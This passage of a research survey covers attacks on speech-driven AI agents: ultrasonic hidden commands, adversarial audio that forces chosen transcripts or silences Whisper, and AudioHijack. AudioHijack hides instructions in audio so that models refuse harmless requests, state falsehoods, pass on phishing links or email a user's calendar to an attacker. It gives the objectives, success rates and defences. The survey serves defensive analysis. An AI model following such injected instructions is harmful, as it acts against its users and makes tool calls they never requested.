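Manufacturers have known about the problem since 2017, but recent phones are still vulnerable. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked six phones, including an iPhone 13, a Galaxy S24 and a Huawei Mate X6, through tabletops. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which smears the speech. They improved on SurfingAttack by estimating the distance to the phone and correcting for this dispersion in advance. They woke the assistants at a median rate above 89.8%, while SurfingAttack reached at most 74% on the same phones. Full commands worked less often, with a median success rate above 82.8%.

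*A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) describes an attempt to make the equipment easier to carry.

In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a modern speech-driven agent. They also use an ordinary loudspeaker and near-ultrasound, but they measure how typical microphones distort the signal and compensate for it to deliver long passages as well as short commands. They played the signal to three recording devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro, and passed the recordings to language models. With office, park, restaurant or street noise in the background, word error rates were between 2.1% and 4.3%.

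Thirty-two listeners tried to tell recordings with the hidden signal from recordings without it. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The youngest listener was 21, so the test doesn't show whether children or teenagers would have noticed the signal.

Two of the models, GLM-4-Voice and Qwen-Omni-Turbo, are audio-language models, which take sound directly. Ling and colleagues used hidden speech to request things the models are supposed to refuse, and scored compliance from 0 to 1. GLM-4-Voice scored 0.98 and Qwen-Omni-Turbo 0.58, so taking sound directly did not protect them. The scores depend on whether the model recognised the speech and whether the wording overcame its training to refuse. A false price would probably only need to be recognised, since a negotiating agent has no reason to refuse to process a number. Distance hardly mattered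 in a similar test with Grok-4, which worked from a transcript and scored 0.78 at 1 metre and 0.76 at 4 metres.

These tests used recordings, however. In a live call, the phone and the calling service may apply echo cancellation and noise reduction that would weaken or remove the hidden speech.

### Defences and how well they worked

The most direct remedy is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues recommended this in 2017 and cited the iPhone 6 Plus as a phone that resisted well, but they did not build or test a new design. NUIT also failed on the iPhone 6 Plus. Xia and colleagues found that the phone's amplifier had low gain, which made the non-linearity weak. They advise against copying this feature because it also makes the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice. A microphone that resists ultrasound without this drawback may still be possible.

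Zhang and colleagues also proposed a circuit in front of the filter that would detect ultrasound carrying speech, work out the hidden command and subtract it. They reported no measurements for this circuit either, and it would not protect phones people already own.

Software can look for traces that the conversion leaves in the recovered speech. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten clips of "Hey Siri", five ordinary recordings and five recovered from ultrasound, and it classified all 14 test clips correctly. Only seven of the test clips were attacks, however, and a detector that catches 65% of attacks would catch all seven about one time in 20. Xia and colleagues argue that an attacker can evade such detectors with a specially designed signal, and give their own NUIT signal as an example.

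Another approach is to compare the recovered speech with any ultrasound left in the recording, but the phone's own filter can prevent this. Ling and colleagues found that two of their three devices, including the iPhone 14 Pro, removed the near-ultrasound before software could examine it. The filter acted too late to stop the hidden command, but it removed the signal needed for the comparison. Only the third device, a Redmi Note 12, kept enough of that signal.

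Xia and colleagues designed a detector for NUIT that produced no false positives or false negatives, but they tested it only in simulation because they could not install it on their devices. They accept that devices with several microphones or other extra sensors can detect inaudible attacks, but object that most devices lack this hardware. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes EarArray, a detection method of this kind, which relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound.

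Jamming has the best measured result. In the defence that Liu and colleagues propose, the phone's loudspeaker continuously plays an inaudible signal. When an ultrasonic attack arrives, the microphone's non-linearity mixes the two signals, and the recovered command contains interference that the researchers computed to confuse the recogniser. At 50 cm, this blocked over 98% of attempts with DolphinAttack, SurfingAttack and the researchers' own attack. Normal commands continued to work, because ordinary speech contains no ultrasonic tone to bring the interference into the speech range. The three attacks were not designed to get around jamming, so the result does not cover an adaptive attack. Jamming would not stop a laser attack either, since it relies on ultrasound from the attacker.

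A tablecloth is a much cheaper option against attacks through a table. Ning Zhang, one of the SurfingAttack researchers, told SciTechDaily that people could put the phone on one because soft woven fabric transmits the vibrations poorly.

Speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the owner, has worked poorly. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri to recognise one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others. Thirty-five of them woke it, and all 89 could give it a command once it was awake, because Siri checked the voice only for the wake phrase. Six years later, Xia and colleagues still knew of no voice assistant that checked who was giving the command. Voice cloning has also improved, and Liu and colleagues needed only about five seconds of the owner's speech to clone the voice. Many of a freight agent's callers may also be strangers, so it would have no samples of their voices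 to check against.

Some protections for language models do not help here. A filter that screens transcripts for dangerous requests could stop some of the hidden instructions that Ling and colleagues used, but it would let "nineteen hundred" through because the text is harmless regardless of who said it.

### What happens on a phone call

All of these attacks act on a microphone close to the attacker's loudspeaker, transmitter or laser. On a call to an agent that runs on a server, that microphone is in the caller's phone. Suppose a rival plays ultrasound near the haulier while he is talking to the shipper's agent. The telephone line can't carry ultrasound, but if the haulier's phone has already turned it into speech, the line will carry that speech along with his own.

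Zhang and colleagues used this effect in their measurements. They could not install analysis software on the Apple Watch or the Amazon Echo, so they used calls and playback of logged commands to examine on another device what the microphones had recovered. The effect also means that the attack is inaudible only until the microphone picks it up. Someone who played back the shipper's recording of the call could hear the false price, perhaps in a voice that was obviously not the haulier's.

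A press article, *The NUIT Attack Uses Near-Ultrasound Audio to Silently Command Your Voice Assistant*, claims that attackers could also send NUIT signals through voice calls and Zoom meetings. The connection would have to carry frequencies above 16,000 Hz, which a telephone line does not, though a high-quality video meeting might. The signal would also have to play through a loudspeaker at the receiving end and reach a microphone in the same room. The attack could therefore threaten a smart speaker beside someone's laptop, but not a software agent that receives the call as data.

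The haulier would gain nothing from ultrasound, because he can say whatever price he likes. The attack would be useful only to a third party. DolphinAttack, SurfingAttack and NUIT all assume that the owner is not using the device, and the attackers in the last two also had to keep the assistant's replies from being noticed. A haulier on a call, however, is using his phone and hears every reply.

A hidden "yes" may be a more realistic threat than a false price, because short phrases survived noise best in these experiments. If the agent reads back an offer and asks the haulier to confirm it, the hidden "yes" could close the deal while he is still deciding.

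## Recordings altered to produce a chosen transcript

An ultrasonic attack adds a second voice, which anyone who plays back the call can hear. A subtler attack slightly alters the waveform of the original speech, so that a person still hears "twenty-one hundred" but the recogniser transcribes "twenty-four hundred". Someone who handles a recording before the agent receives it, such as a middleman who forwards a haulier's voicemail, is best placed to do this.

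### The smallest change that works

Before 2018, the best attack of this kind could only replace a phrase with one that sounded similar. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed that restriction. They attacked DeepSpeech, an early neural recogniser, in a white-box setting. Given a recording x and a transcript t of their choice, they looked for the perturbation δ that would

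minimise |δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), with δ quieter than a set limit.

The first term keeps the perturbation small. In the second, the loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the recogniser assigns to t, and the constant c sets the loss's weight. The loss is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. Each time the search succeeded, Carlini and Wagner lowered the loudness limit and searched again, until they could find no perturbation that worked.

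The search follows the gradient, which measures how a slight change to each sample in the recording would affect the loss. Changing any one sample has little effect, but an attacker who knows the gradient can shift all of them in the most harmful direction at once.

A simplified example shows how much this helps. Imagine a linear recogniser that only has to tell "fifteen" from "fifty". It multiplies each audio sample by a fixed weight and adds up the results, then writes "fifteen" if the total is positive and "fifty" if it is negative. A one-second recording of "fifteen" has 16,000 samples, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the total comes to 0.1. The attacker changes every sample by 0.001, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, so the new total is:

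0.1 − 16,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06

The recogniser now writes "fifty". Random noise of the same size would typically change the total by only √16,000 × 0.00001, or about 0.001, because its ups and downs mostly cancel out. The noise would have to be about 80 times stronger to have even a one-in-six chance of changing the word.

Real recognisers are not linear, so the best direction changes as the waveform changes. Carlini and Wagner found that a single step along the gradient could make a transcript wrong but could not produce a chosen sentence. They needed many small steps to do that, recomputing the gradient each time.

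Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on 100 recordings, with ten wrong transcripts as targets for each. DeepSpeech produced the exact target every time. On average, the perturbation was 31 dB quieter than the recording, which they compare to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. Each extra character in the target required a perturbation only about 0.1 dB louder, so a longer price would be almost as easy to produce as a shorter one. Silence was the easiest target, since a perturbation more than 45 dB quieter than the speech could make DeepSpeech write nothing.

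Prices may be a convenient target because many number words sound alike. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* reports, also for DeepSpeech, that perturbations exploit systematic confusions between speech sounds. Even older attacks, which were limited to similar-sounding phrases, might therefore have been able to turn "fifteen" into "fifty".

However, faint random noise undid the perturbations. Carlini and Wagner could make them withstand noise by allowing about 10 dB more distortion, and MP3 compression by allowing about 15 dB more. The perturbations did not work when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, so in this form the attack could be used in a forwarded voicemail but not in a conversation in a room.

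### From files to loudspeakers

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, got DeepSpeech to accept perturbed audio over the air by simulating playback during the search. Instead of minimising the loss for one digital file, they minimised its average over many simulated rooms:

minimise E[ℓ(room(x + δ) + noise, t)] + ε · |δ|

Here E is the average over random noise and 615 measured room echoes, and ε sets the penalty for a large perturbation. The researchers also kept the perturbation within frequencies that ordinary loudspeakers and microphones handle well. A telephone line carries those frequencies too, but they did not test the attack on a call.

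Yakura and Sakuma hid three phrases, "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google", in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. When a loudspeaker played the clips half a metre from the microphone, DeepSpeech recognised the hidden phrase in all ten plays of each of the six combinations of clip and phrase. The attack also worked every time over FM radio. Three phrases are a small sample next to Carlini and Wagner's 1,000 targets, but each combination took more than 18 hours to test in a quiet room.

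The perturbations were much louder than those for digital files. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation was almost as powerful as the music. Yakura and Sakuma surveyed 25 listeners for each clip, and between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal. None heard the hidden phrase, and even when they could choose from a list of eight phrases, no more than two of the 25 picked the right one. One listener said that a clip sounded "like hearing over a bad Skype connection or phone call", which would be unlikely to arouse suspicion on an actual call.

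*Imperio* (2019) extends this approach to Kaldi, another recogniser. Its attack worked without prior knowledge of the room's characteristics, and even without a direct line of sight between loudspeaker and microphone.

### Hiding under louder sounds

A perturbation does not have to be quiet if a louder sound covers it. When two sounds have similar frequencies, the louder one can stop people from hearing the other, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses this effect by discarding details that other sounds would mask.

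Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculated how loud a sound could be at each frequency and moment before a listener would notice it over the speech. They then replaced the general penalty on loudness with a penalty that applies only above this threshold:

penalty = average over frequencies of max(p − θ, 0)

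where p is the level of the perturbation and θ is the threshold, both in decibels. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, a perturbation at 38 dB adds nothing to the penalty and one at 45 dB adds 5.

An attack on Lingvo, a Google speech recogniser, made it produce the attacker's chosen sentence for all 1,000 test recordings. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without error.

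None of the perturbations hidden by masking worked once room echoes were simulated. When Qin and colleagues optimised for echoes as well, the attack succeeded in about half of the tests, but most listeners could hear it. The table compares their results with those of Yakura and Sakuma.

| Audio | Setting for the attack | Success rate | Listeners who noticed noise or something abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
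| Unaltered speech | None | Not applicable | 19% |
| Speech altered without masking | Digital file | 100% | 66% |
| Speech altered with masking | Digital file | 100% | 23% |
| Speech altered with masking and made robust to echoes | Simulated rooms | 50% | 83% |
| Music with a hidden phrase | Real room, 0.5 m | 100% | 32–56% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. When listeners compared a masked version with the original, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A person checking a shipper's call log would rarely have an original for comparison. The 83% comes from a separate group of listeners, only 6% of whom heard noise in unaltered speech. Yakura and Sakuma did not report how many people found the unaltered music abnormal, so their range may overstate how noticeable the attack was.

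Masking also makes the signal-to-noise ratio a poor guide to what people hear. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, used a similar method to make DeepSpeech transcribe 100 recordings as "open the door". The perturbation was stronger, lowering the ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, but an automatic speech-quality score with a maximum of 4.5 rose from 3.3 to 4.0.

Szurley and Kolter also played the original speech and the perturbation from separate loudspeakers, which is closer to a bystander's position. The recogniser produced exactly the target phrase in three of four trials when a language model helped it choose the words. But the loudspeakers were only inches from the microphone, in a chamber built to absorb echoes.

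### Attacking a commercial service from outside

All of these attacks need the recogniser's parameters, which companies that sell transcription usually keep secret. In *PhantomSound*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM using only the transcripts those services returned.

A service may return nothing when the audio is unclear, so the attacker can't tell whether a change helped. When Guo and colleagues mixed the words "stop" and "backward", for example, Google's service gave no transcript. They therefore built their perturbations from phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, which were more likely than random noise to produce a transcript.

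PhantomSound needed an average of about 300 requests for an untargeted attack and about 1,500 for a targeted one. An earlier black-box attack needed about 30,000 requests to produce a chosen transcript, but it always succeeded, while PhantomSound succeeded 68% of the time.

The closest result to an attack on a spoken price is an attempt to change "call mom" to "call 911", which worked on Microsoft's and Amazon's services but failed on Google's and IBM's. An attack that changed "turn right" to "turn left" worked on all four. Some untargeted attacks produced numbers by accident. For example, Google's service transcribed "follow" as "four", and Microsoft's transcribed "yes" as "4". An agent that has just asked for a price might well mistake such a number for part of the answer.

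Computing a targeted perturbation took about 10 minutes with Google's service and nine hours with Amazon's, most of it spent waiting for the service to respond. That is too slow for an attacker who has to react during a call, but someone who knows what the speaker will say can prepare in advance. The attacker would also need to know which service the agent uses. Both cascades that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested relied on a commercial recogniser, so an attacker could presumably have bought access to the same product.

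Guo and colleagues also played perturbations from a loudspeaker 50 cm away, timed to coincide with a spoken command. Targeted attacks succeeded in 68% to 76% of trials, depending on the service. These rates cover only perturbations that had already worked as digital files, so an attacker starting from scratch would succeed less often. Success fell steadily as the timing became less accurate. A perturbation computed for one man's voice worked on more than half of other men's voices but on fewer than 40% of women's.

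In a study with 20 volunteers, most heard the perturbation at close range, but fewer than half considered it abnormal. At two metres, only 10% did. The method could not substantially change long sentences, but a negotiator's answer can be as short as "twenty-one hundred".

### One sound that silences any sentence

A perturbation computed for one sentence does not work if the speaker says something else. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem with a universal attack, a single sound that works when placed before almost any speech.

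Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time and finishes with a hidden marker that means the text is complete. Raina and colleagues searched for a short sound a that would make this marker the first thing it wrote:

maximise ∏ P(first output = end marker | a, then xⱼ)

The product runs over many training recordings xⱼ, so the sound has to work with all of them. The resulting sound lasts 0.64 seconds and probably resembles static. When it was added to the start of new recordings, eight versions of Whisper returned an empty transcript between 97.8% and 99.7% of the time. It also worked on more than 90% of recordings from other collections, including TED talks and BBC broadcasts.

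The attack was less reliable with long recordings. When it failed to silence one medium-sized version completely, the transcript still shrank from an average of 43 words to 25, almost entirely because words were missing. A partial transcript could be worse for a negotiation agent than an empty one, which the agent can handle by asking the caller to repeat the price. If "eighteen to twenty-one hundred" is transcribed as "eighteen", the agent has a plausible offer and no obvious reason to ask.

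*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) deliberately aims for partial suppression and finds that, against smaller versions of Whisper, the sound can be less audible and keep most of its effect. It also suggests that a low-pass filter might defend against the attack. A telephone line already filters out high frequencies, but no one appears to have tested whether the attack survives a call. In both papers, the attacker can insert the sound into the audio. *GhostPrefix* (2026) extends this work with universal sounds that do not have to be synchronised with the speech.

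Each silencing sound is specific to the versions of Whisper the attacker computed it for. Raina and colleagues could compute one that worked on several versions at once, but they thought it unlikely that a sound would work on a version left out of the search.

### Newer recognisers

Recognisers have improved greatly since DeepSpeech, but recent attacks still produce large errors. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked live speech, which requires computing a perturbation for words not yet spoken. They therefore had a language model predict how the sentence would continue, then used the prediction and the speech so far to shape the next three seconds of the perturbation.

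A live attack raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, a widely used recogniser, from about 2% to 35.6% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. This was about three times the effect of the best earlier live attack. Computing each three-second perturbation took 0.6 seconds on average. When the tests assumed no delay, a condition a real attacker would not have, the live attack even outperformed a standard attack that had access to the entire recording.

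A language model can probably predict that a price will follow "I'd need at least", but it can't predict which one. Predicting that much may be enough for an untargeted attack like this one, which only has to make the transcript wrong. To change one price into another, the attacker would have to know the original price in advance or react as the speaker said it.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that instead changes an internal representation of the speech, then rebuilds the recording with a neural vocoder, a model that generates audio. The whole recording is new, so there is no faint added noise to listen for. Audio altered using a small version of Whisper caused a word error rate of 52.96% in the large version.

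*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) gives an example of how severe these failures can be. The speaker says "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home". With random noise added, the large version of Whisper got one word wrong. Under attack, it produced an unrelated sentence about the Olympics and then repeated "have fun watching people?" three times. The word error rate was 250%, which can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

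These results are for untargeted attacks, and a sensible negotiating agent would not be misled by nonsensical text about the Olympics. None of the studies reports errors on spoken amounts separately, so they don't show how often an attacker could make a current recogniser transcribe a particular wrong price.

### Defences against attackers who know about them

The fragility of early perturbations suggested a way to detect them. If slight noise destroys the attacker's transcript but leaves ordinary speech intelligible, a defender can transcribe the audio twice, once as received and once after a small distortion. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, turned this into a general test. It classifies a recording x as an attack if

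d(C(x), C(g(x))) > threshold,

where C(x) is the transcript, g is the distortion and d is the share of characters that differ between the two transcripts. *Catch Me If You Can* (2021), which used WaveGuard to test a black-box attack, gives the example of lowering the sampling rate and then raising it again. The recogniser itself needs no retraining.

Hussain and colleagues report that most of the five distortions they tried reliably separated clean recordings from four existing attacks. But those attacks were not designed to get around the test. An adaptive attacker can search for a perturbation that gives the same false transcript with and without the distortion. Yakura and Sakuma used the same idea to make their audio work when played in a room.

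An earlier detector had already failed in this way. It transcribed the first part of a recording separately and compared the result with the beginning of the full transcript. According to Hussain and colleagues, other researchers later fooled it 100% of the time with little extra perturbation, by optimising for several points at once where the detector might cut the recording.

WaveGuard did better, but only with some distortions. Adaptive attacks got past simple filtering and compression with small changes to the audio. Two other distortions reduce the audio to a compact description of the features that matter to human hearing, then rebuild it. Even an attacker with full knowledge of the defence had to make the perturbation audible to defeat them.

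Other defences try to make the recogniser give the right transcript despite the attack. Adversarial training adds attacked recordings to the training data, which takes considerable extra computation, and purification tries to clean the audio before it reaches the recogniser. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tests its attack against both, including the purifier AudioPure, and reports that the attack remained effective. This may be because these defences mainly target small changes to the waveform, whereas the vocoder produces a new waveform.

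Some security products check whether a voice comes from a live person or a loudspeaker. Guo and colleagues tested three such checks, and each accepted their attack at least 95% of the time, because a real person was speaking and the loudspeaker added only the perturbation.

WaveGuard, which Hussain and colleagues developed for attacks that replace whole phrases or cause large errors, may also miss a false price. Suppose an attacker changes "eighteen to twenty-one hundred" to "eighteen to twenty-four hundred", and WaveGuard's distortion restores the original words. The two transcripts differ by only 3 of about 30 characters, or 10%. In a 300-character message, the same difference is 1%, which could easily fall below the threshold.

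A negotiating agent could avoid this by comparing only the amounts in the two transcripts and checking whenever they differ. It could also compare the amounts from two unrelated recognisers, since an attacker would then have to make both output the same wrong price. Raina and colleagues mention using several models as a possible defence, but object that it multiplies the computation required and that few deployed systems do it. The extra computation would be easier to justify for a single sentence that sets the price of a load.

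Either comparison would often raise a false alarm, because the cascades in the Spanish phone test got about one in eight amounts wrong even without an attacker. On a live call, a false alarm takes only a few seconds to resolve, because the agent can read the price back and ask whether it is right. With a forwarded voicemail, the agent would have to call the haulier directly, since asking the middleman would let the attacker confirm the false price.

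## AudioHijack: hidden instructions in ordinary audio

In auditory prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in audio that a model processes for its user. For example, if a shipper's agent runs on an audio-language model, a middleman who forwards a haulier's voicemail could alter the recording so that the agent follows the middleman's instruction. Comparing the amounts in two transcripts might not reveal the attack, because the middleman can leave the haulier's price unchanged.

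Chen and colleagues call their version of this attack AudioHijack. They cite only one predecessor, a 2023 proof of concept in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked two models with sounds that people could hear. Hou, He and colleagues also tested five audio-language models with malicious audio in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* and found large differences in how well the models resisted it.

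In auditory prompt injection the user is the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The model's reply to an injection may contain nothing forbidden. For example, an attacker who can make an agent say "Sorry, I'm unable to help" at will can stop it from working. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives little protection.

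The altered audio might be in a video or song the user uploads. Some self-hosted assistants also fetch media from web pages and chat messages without asking, so the user may not know the model has processed the recording.

### Making the model write the instruction

The simplest attack would be to mix a spoken instruction into the recording, but people could hear it, and some models don't follow spoken instructions. An attacker could also alter the sound until the model's internal representation of it matched that of a written instruction, but this often fails because models represent sound and text very differently.

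Chen and colleagues target the model's reply instead. They alter the recording so that the reply contains a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as an offer to email the user's calendar to a particular address. A language model chooses each word based on everything before it, including its own earlier words, so once it has written that it will send the calendar, it usually calls the tools to do it.

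The search for such a recording resembles Carlini and Wagner's, with extra terms:

minimise E[ℓ(x, c, r)] + α · D + β · A

Here x is the altered recording, c is a user's request and r is the reply the attacker wants. The loss ℓ shrinks as that reply becomes more likely, and E is its average over many sample requests. D measures how much x differs from a copy of the original recording with a natural echo added. A is positive when the model's attention to the recording is too low, and α and β weight the last two terms.

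### Gradients through discrete tokens

This search needs a gradient, which some audio-language models block. They divide the sound into short pieces, compare each piece with a fixed list of reference sounds, and keep only the number of the nearest one, called an audio token. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the token the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to adjust the sound.

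Suppose there are only two reference sounds, at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and a piece of the recording lies at 0.30. Moving it to 0.31 changes nothing, because 0 is still nearer. Chen and colleagues get around this by calculating the gradient as if the model used a blend of both tokens, with more weight on the nearer one:

weight of token 0 = e^(−d₀) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁)),

where d₀ and d₁ are the distances to the two reference sounds. At 0.30 the weight is 59.9%, and at 0.31 it is 59.4%. The difference is small, but it reveals which direction makes the other token more likely. The model still uses a single token when it produces its reply, and the blend serves only to calculate the gradient. The full method also adds random noise to the weights, so that the search samples different tokens.

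### Requests the attacker cannot know

A recording that hijacks the model when the user asks for a transcript may do nothing when the user asks for a summary. Chen and colleagues therefore computed each recording using 100 different requests, some typed and some spoken, and tested it on 100 others.

They also looked at why attacks fail on new requests. When a language model writes a word, it gives each part of the earlier material an attention weight, which determines how much that part contributes. In failed attacks, the user's request drew attention away from the altered audio. The last term in the search counteracts this:

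A = max(κ − W, 0)

W is the average share of attention that goes to the altered audio while the model writes the attacker's sentence, and κ is the minimum share the attacker wants. If κ were 3% and the audio received 2%, A would be one percentage point. At 3% or more, A would be zero and the search could work on the other terms.

Chen and colleagues measured what each technique contributed by attacking Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral AI. Recordings computed with a single pair of requests, one typed and one spoken, succeeded on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the misbehaviour. With many requests, the rate was always above 77%. The attention term added 11 to 33 percentage points to the single-pair attack but only 1 to 14 points to the many-request attack, so most of the improvement came from the variety of requests. Even with 20 requests instead of 100, the success rate stayed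 above 64%.

### A perturbation that resembles an echo

In a room, a listener hears each sound followed by fainter copies that have bounced off the walls. Engineers describe this with a list of numbers h, one for each delay:

y(n) = h(0)·x(n) + h(1)·x(n−1) + h(2)·x(n−2) + …

where x(n) is the original sample at time n and y(n) is the sample with the echo. If h is 1, 0, 0.3, for example, each sample gains 30% of the sample two steps before it.

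AudioHijack imitates room echo instead of adding a separate noise to the recording. It gives each short stretch its own list h, starting from the echo of a real room, and adjusts the numbers until the attack works. The term D in the search keeps the numbers close to the real echo. An imitated echo is also easier to hide in pauses because it fades soon after the sound that causes it, whereas a steady added noise is easiest to hear when the speaker is silent.

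The table compares this method with two ways of adding noise to speech. The quality score is an automatic estimate with a maximum of about 4.5.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Speech quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise with a limit on each sample | 9.87 dB | 1.18 |
| Added noise with a penalty on its overall strength | 22.15 dB | 2.23 |
| Imitated echo | 29.27 dB | 3.16 |

Music hid the attack slightly better than speech did, with a ratio of 30.05 dB. Chen and colleagues left out masking, the hiding method used by Qin and colleagues, because earlier work had shown that simple filters can remove it.

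These figures somewhat understate how much the imitated echo changes the recording, because Chen and colleagues compared it with a version that already had an ordinary echo. They also tested no human listeners, so their claim that the attack is imperceptible depends entirely on automatic measures. Someone who played the haulier's voicemail might well notice the echo, though they would probably blame the phone or the room.

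*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* makes only the more modest claim that the noise its attack adds does not spoil normal use of the recording. The attack relies partly on masking, and listeners gave the altered audio an average quality rating of 3.01, just above the level earlier research treats as acceptable. That quality may be enough for an attacker if the recording has to be kept as evidence, because nobody can then replace it with a clean one.

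### Results on 13 models

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 audio-language models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Three use discrete tokens, nine use continuous features, and Kimi-Audio uses both. The attacks aimed at six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming that the recording is empty, refusing a harmless request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link, adopting a different persona such as a pirate's, and misusing a tool.

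The first five kinds had two target sentences each, so testing all ten sentences with 100 new requests on 13 models gave 13,000 trials. The researchers first checked whether the exact target sentence appeared in the reply. Three other language models then judged whether the reply as a whole showed the intended misbehaviour, and the researchers averaged their verdicts.

Average success rates for these five kinds ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 by the second measure, or from 0.79 to 0.96 with the tests of tool misuse included. The judges' measure is more informative because a model can write the attacker's sentence and then retract it. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated falsehoods and corrected them later in the same reply.

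SpeechGPT was much harder to hijack, with success rates from 0.15 to 0.42. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, which gives the attacker few combinations. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio also use discrete tokens but have more than 16,300 each, and the attack worked well on both. A smaller vocabulary might therefore serve as a defence, but it would also discard detail that a negotiating agent may need to tell "fifteen" from "fifty".

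Most tests used 15 seconds of altered audio, and the attack was also less reliable with shorter clips. On Voxtral-Mini, the success rate fell as low as 0.63 with 7.5 seconds and was at least 0.75 with 10 seconds. A voicemail that describes a load and names a price could easily be that long, but a spoken answer such as "twenty-one hundred" lasts only a second or two.

An attacker can also hide the altered stretch in a much longer recording. Chen and colleagues placed a 15-second altered stretch in recordings of company earnings calls and tried to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model, claim that the audio was empty. The success rate was 0.97 in a one-minute clip and 0.58 in a ten-minute clip. Doubling the altered stretch to 30 seconds raised the ten-minute rate to 0.89.

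Making the model's word choices more random weakened the attack but did not stop it. At almost twice Voxtral-Mini's default randomness, the success rate was still above 0.60. Success fell most for attacks that aimed to misuse tools, because a tool call has to follow a strict format. The added randomness would presumably disrupt the agent's legitimate tool calls too.

### From a hijacked reply to a tool call

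Three of the models, Ultravox-v5, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, can call tools. The researchers gave them tools for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending an email, then tried to trigger calls that the user had not requested. They scored each attack as

success = P(call) × P(valid syntax | call) × P(correct execution | valid syntax).

A call counts as correct only if it names the right tool and passes the right details. In the hardest test, the model had to list the user's calendar entries and then email them to the attacker.

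| Model | Tools called | Valid syntax | Correct execution | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox-v5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

The average of the three success rates is 0.79, the lowest in the study. For Voxtral-Mini, the calculation is 0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.59, so nearly all the loss comes from calls the model never made. Chen and colleagues found that it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. This behaviour had not been added as a defence, but it protected Voxtral-Mini better than some of the purpose-built defences they tried later.

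For the single-step attacks, Chen and colleagues compared target replies in ordinary words with target replies formatted as tool calls. The tool-call format worked better in five of six comparisons. On the download test, for example, the success rate against Ultravox-v5 was 1.00 with the tool-call format and 0.86 with ordinary words. The researchers suspect that training has made these models too prone to complete anything that looks like a tool call.

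A freight agent's tool for recording offers takes the same kind of structured input as the email tool, but with an amount instead of an address. None of the tests involved prices, so the rates above don't measure how often an attacker could make an agent record $2,400. But the two-step attack required an exact email address, which is longer than a price. A spending limit in the tool would again cap the loss without preventing it.

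### Microsoft's and Mistral's services

Companies usually run their agents on a provider's servers, where an attacker can't inspect the model. Chen and colleagues generated recordings with openly published models and sent them to related commercial services at Microsoft Azure and Mistral. The first two services in the table run versions of those published models. Voxtral-Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini, the model used to generate the recordings, but a different, larger language model.

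| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear the audio | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Refuses a harmless request | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| States a falsehood | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Passes on a phishing link | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Adopts another persona | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Misuses a tool | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

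The researchers didn't know how these services present tools to the model, but they could still trigger unauthorised searches, downloads and emails. They tested only recordings that had already worked on the local model, 50 for each misbehaviour, so a new recording would succeed less often. Tool misuse worked about 85% of the time on the local Phi-4-Multimodal, so the chance that a new recording would also work on Microsoft's service is nearer 50% than 58%.

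The rate for phishing links on Voxtral-Small was only 0.14. Chen and colleagues conclude that an exact link is hard to produce when the language model differs. An exact price might be hard to produce for the same reason, although it has fewer characters.

The researchers informed both companies. According to Futurism, Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft replied that the study tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", whereas applications often surround a model with other software. It added that it offers developers tools and guidance for adding further layers of protection.

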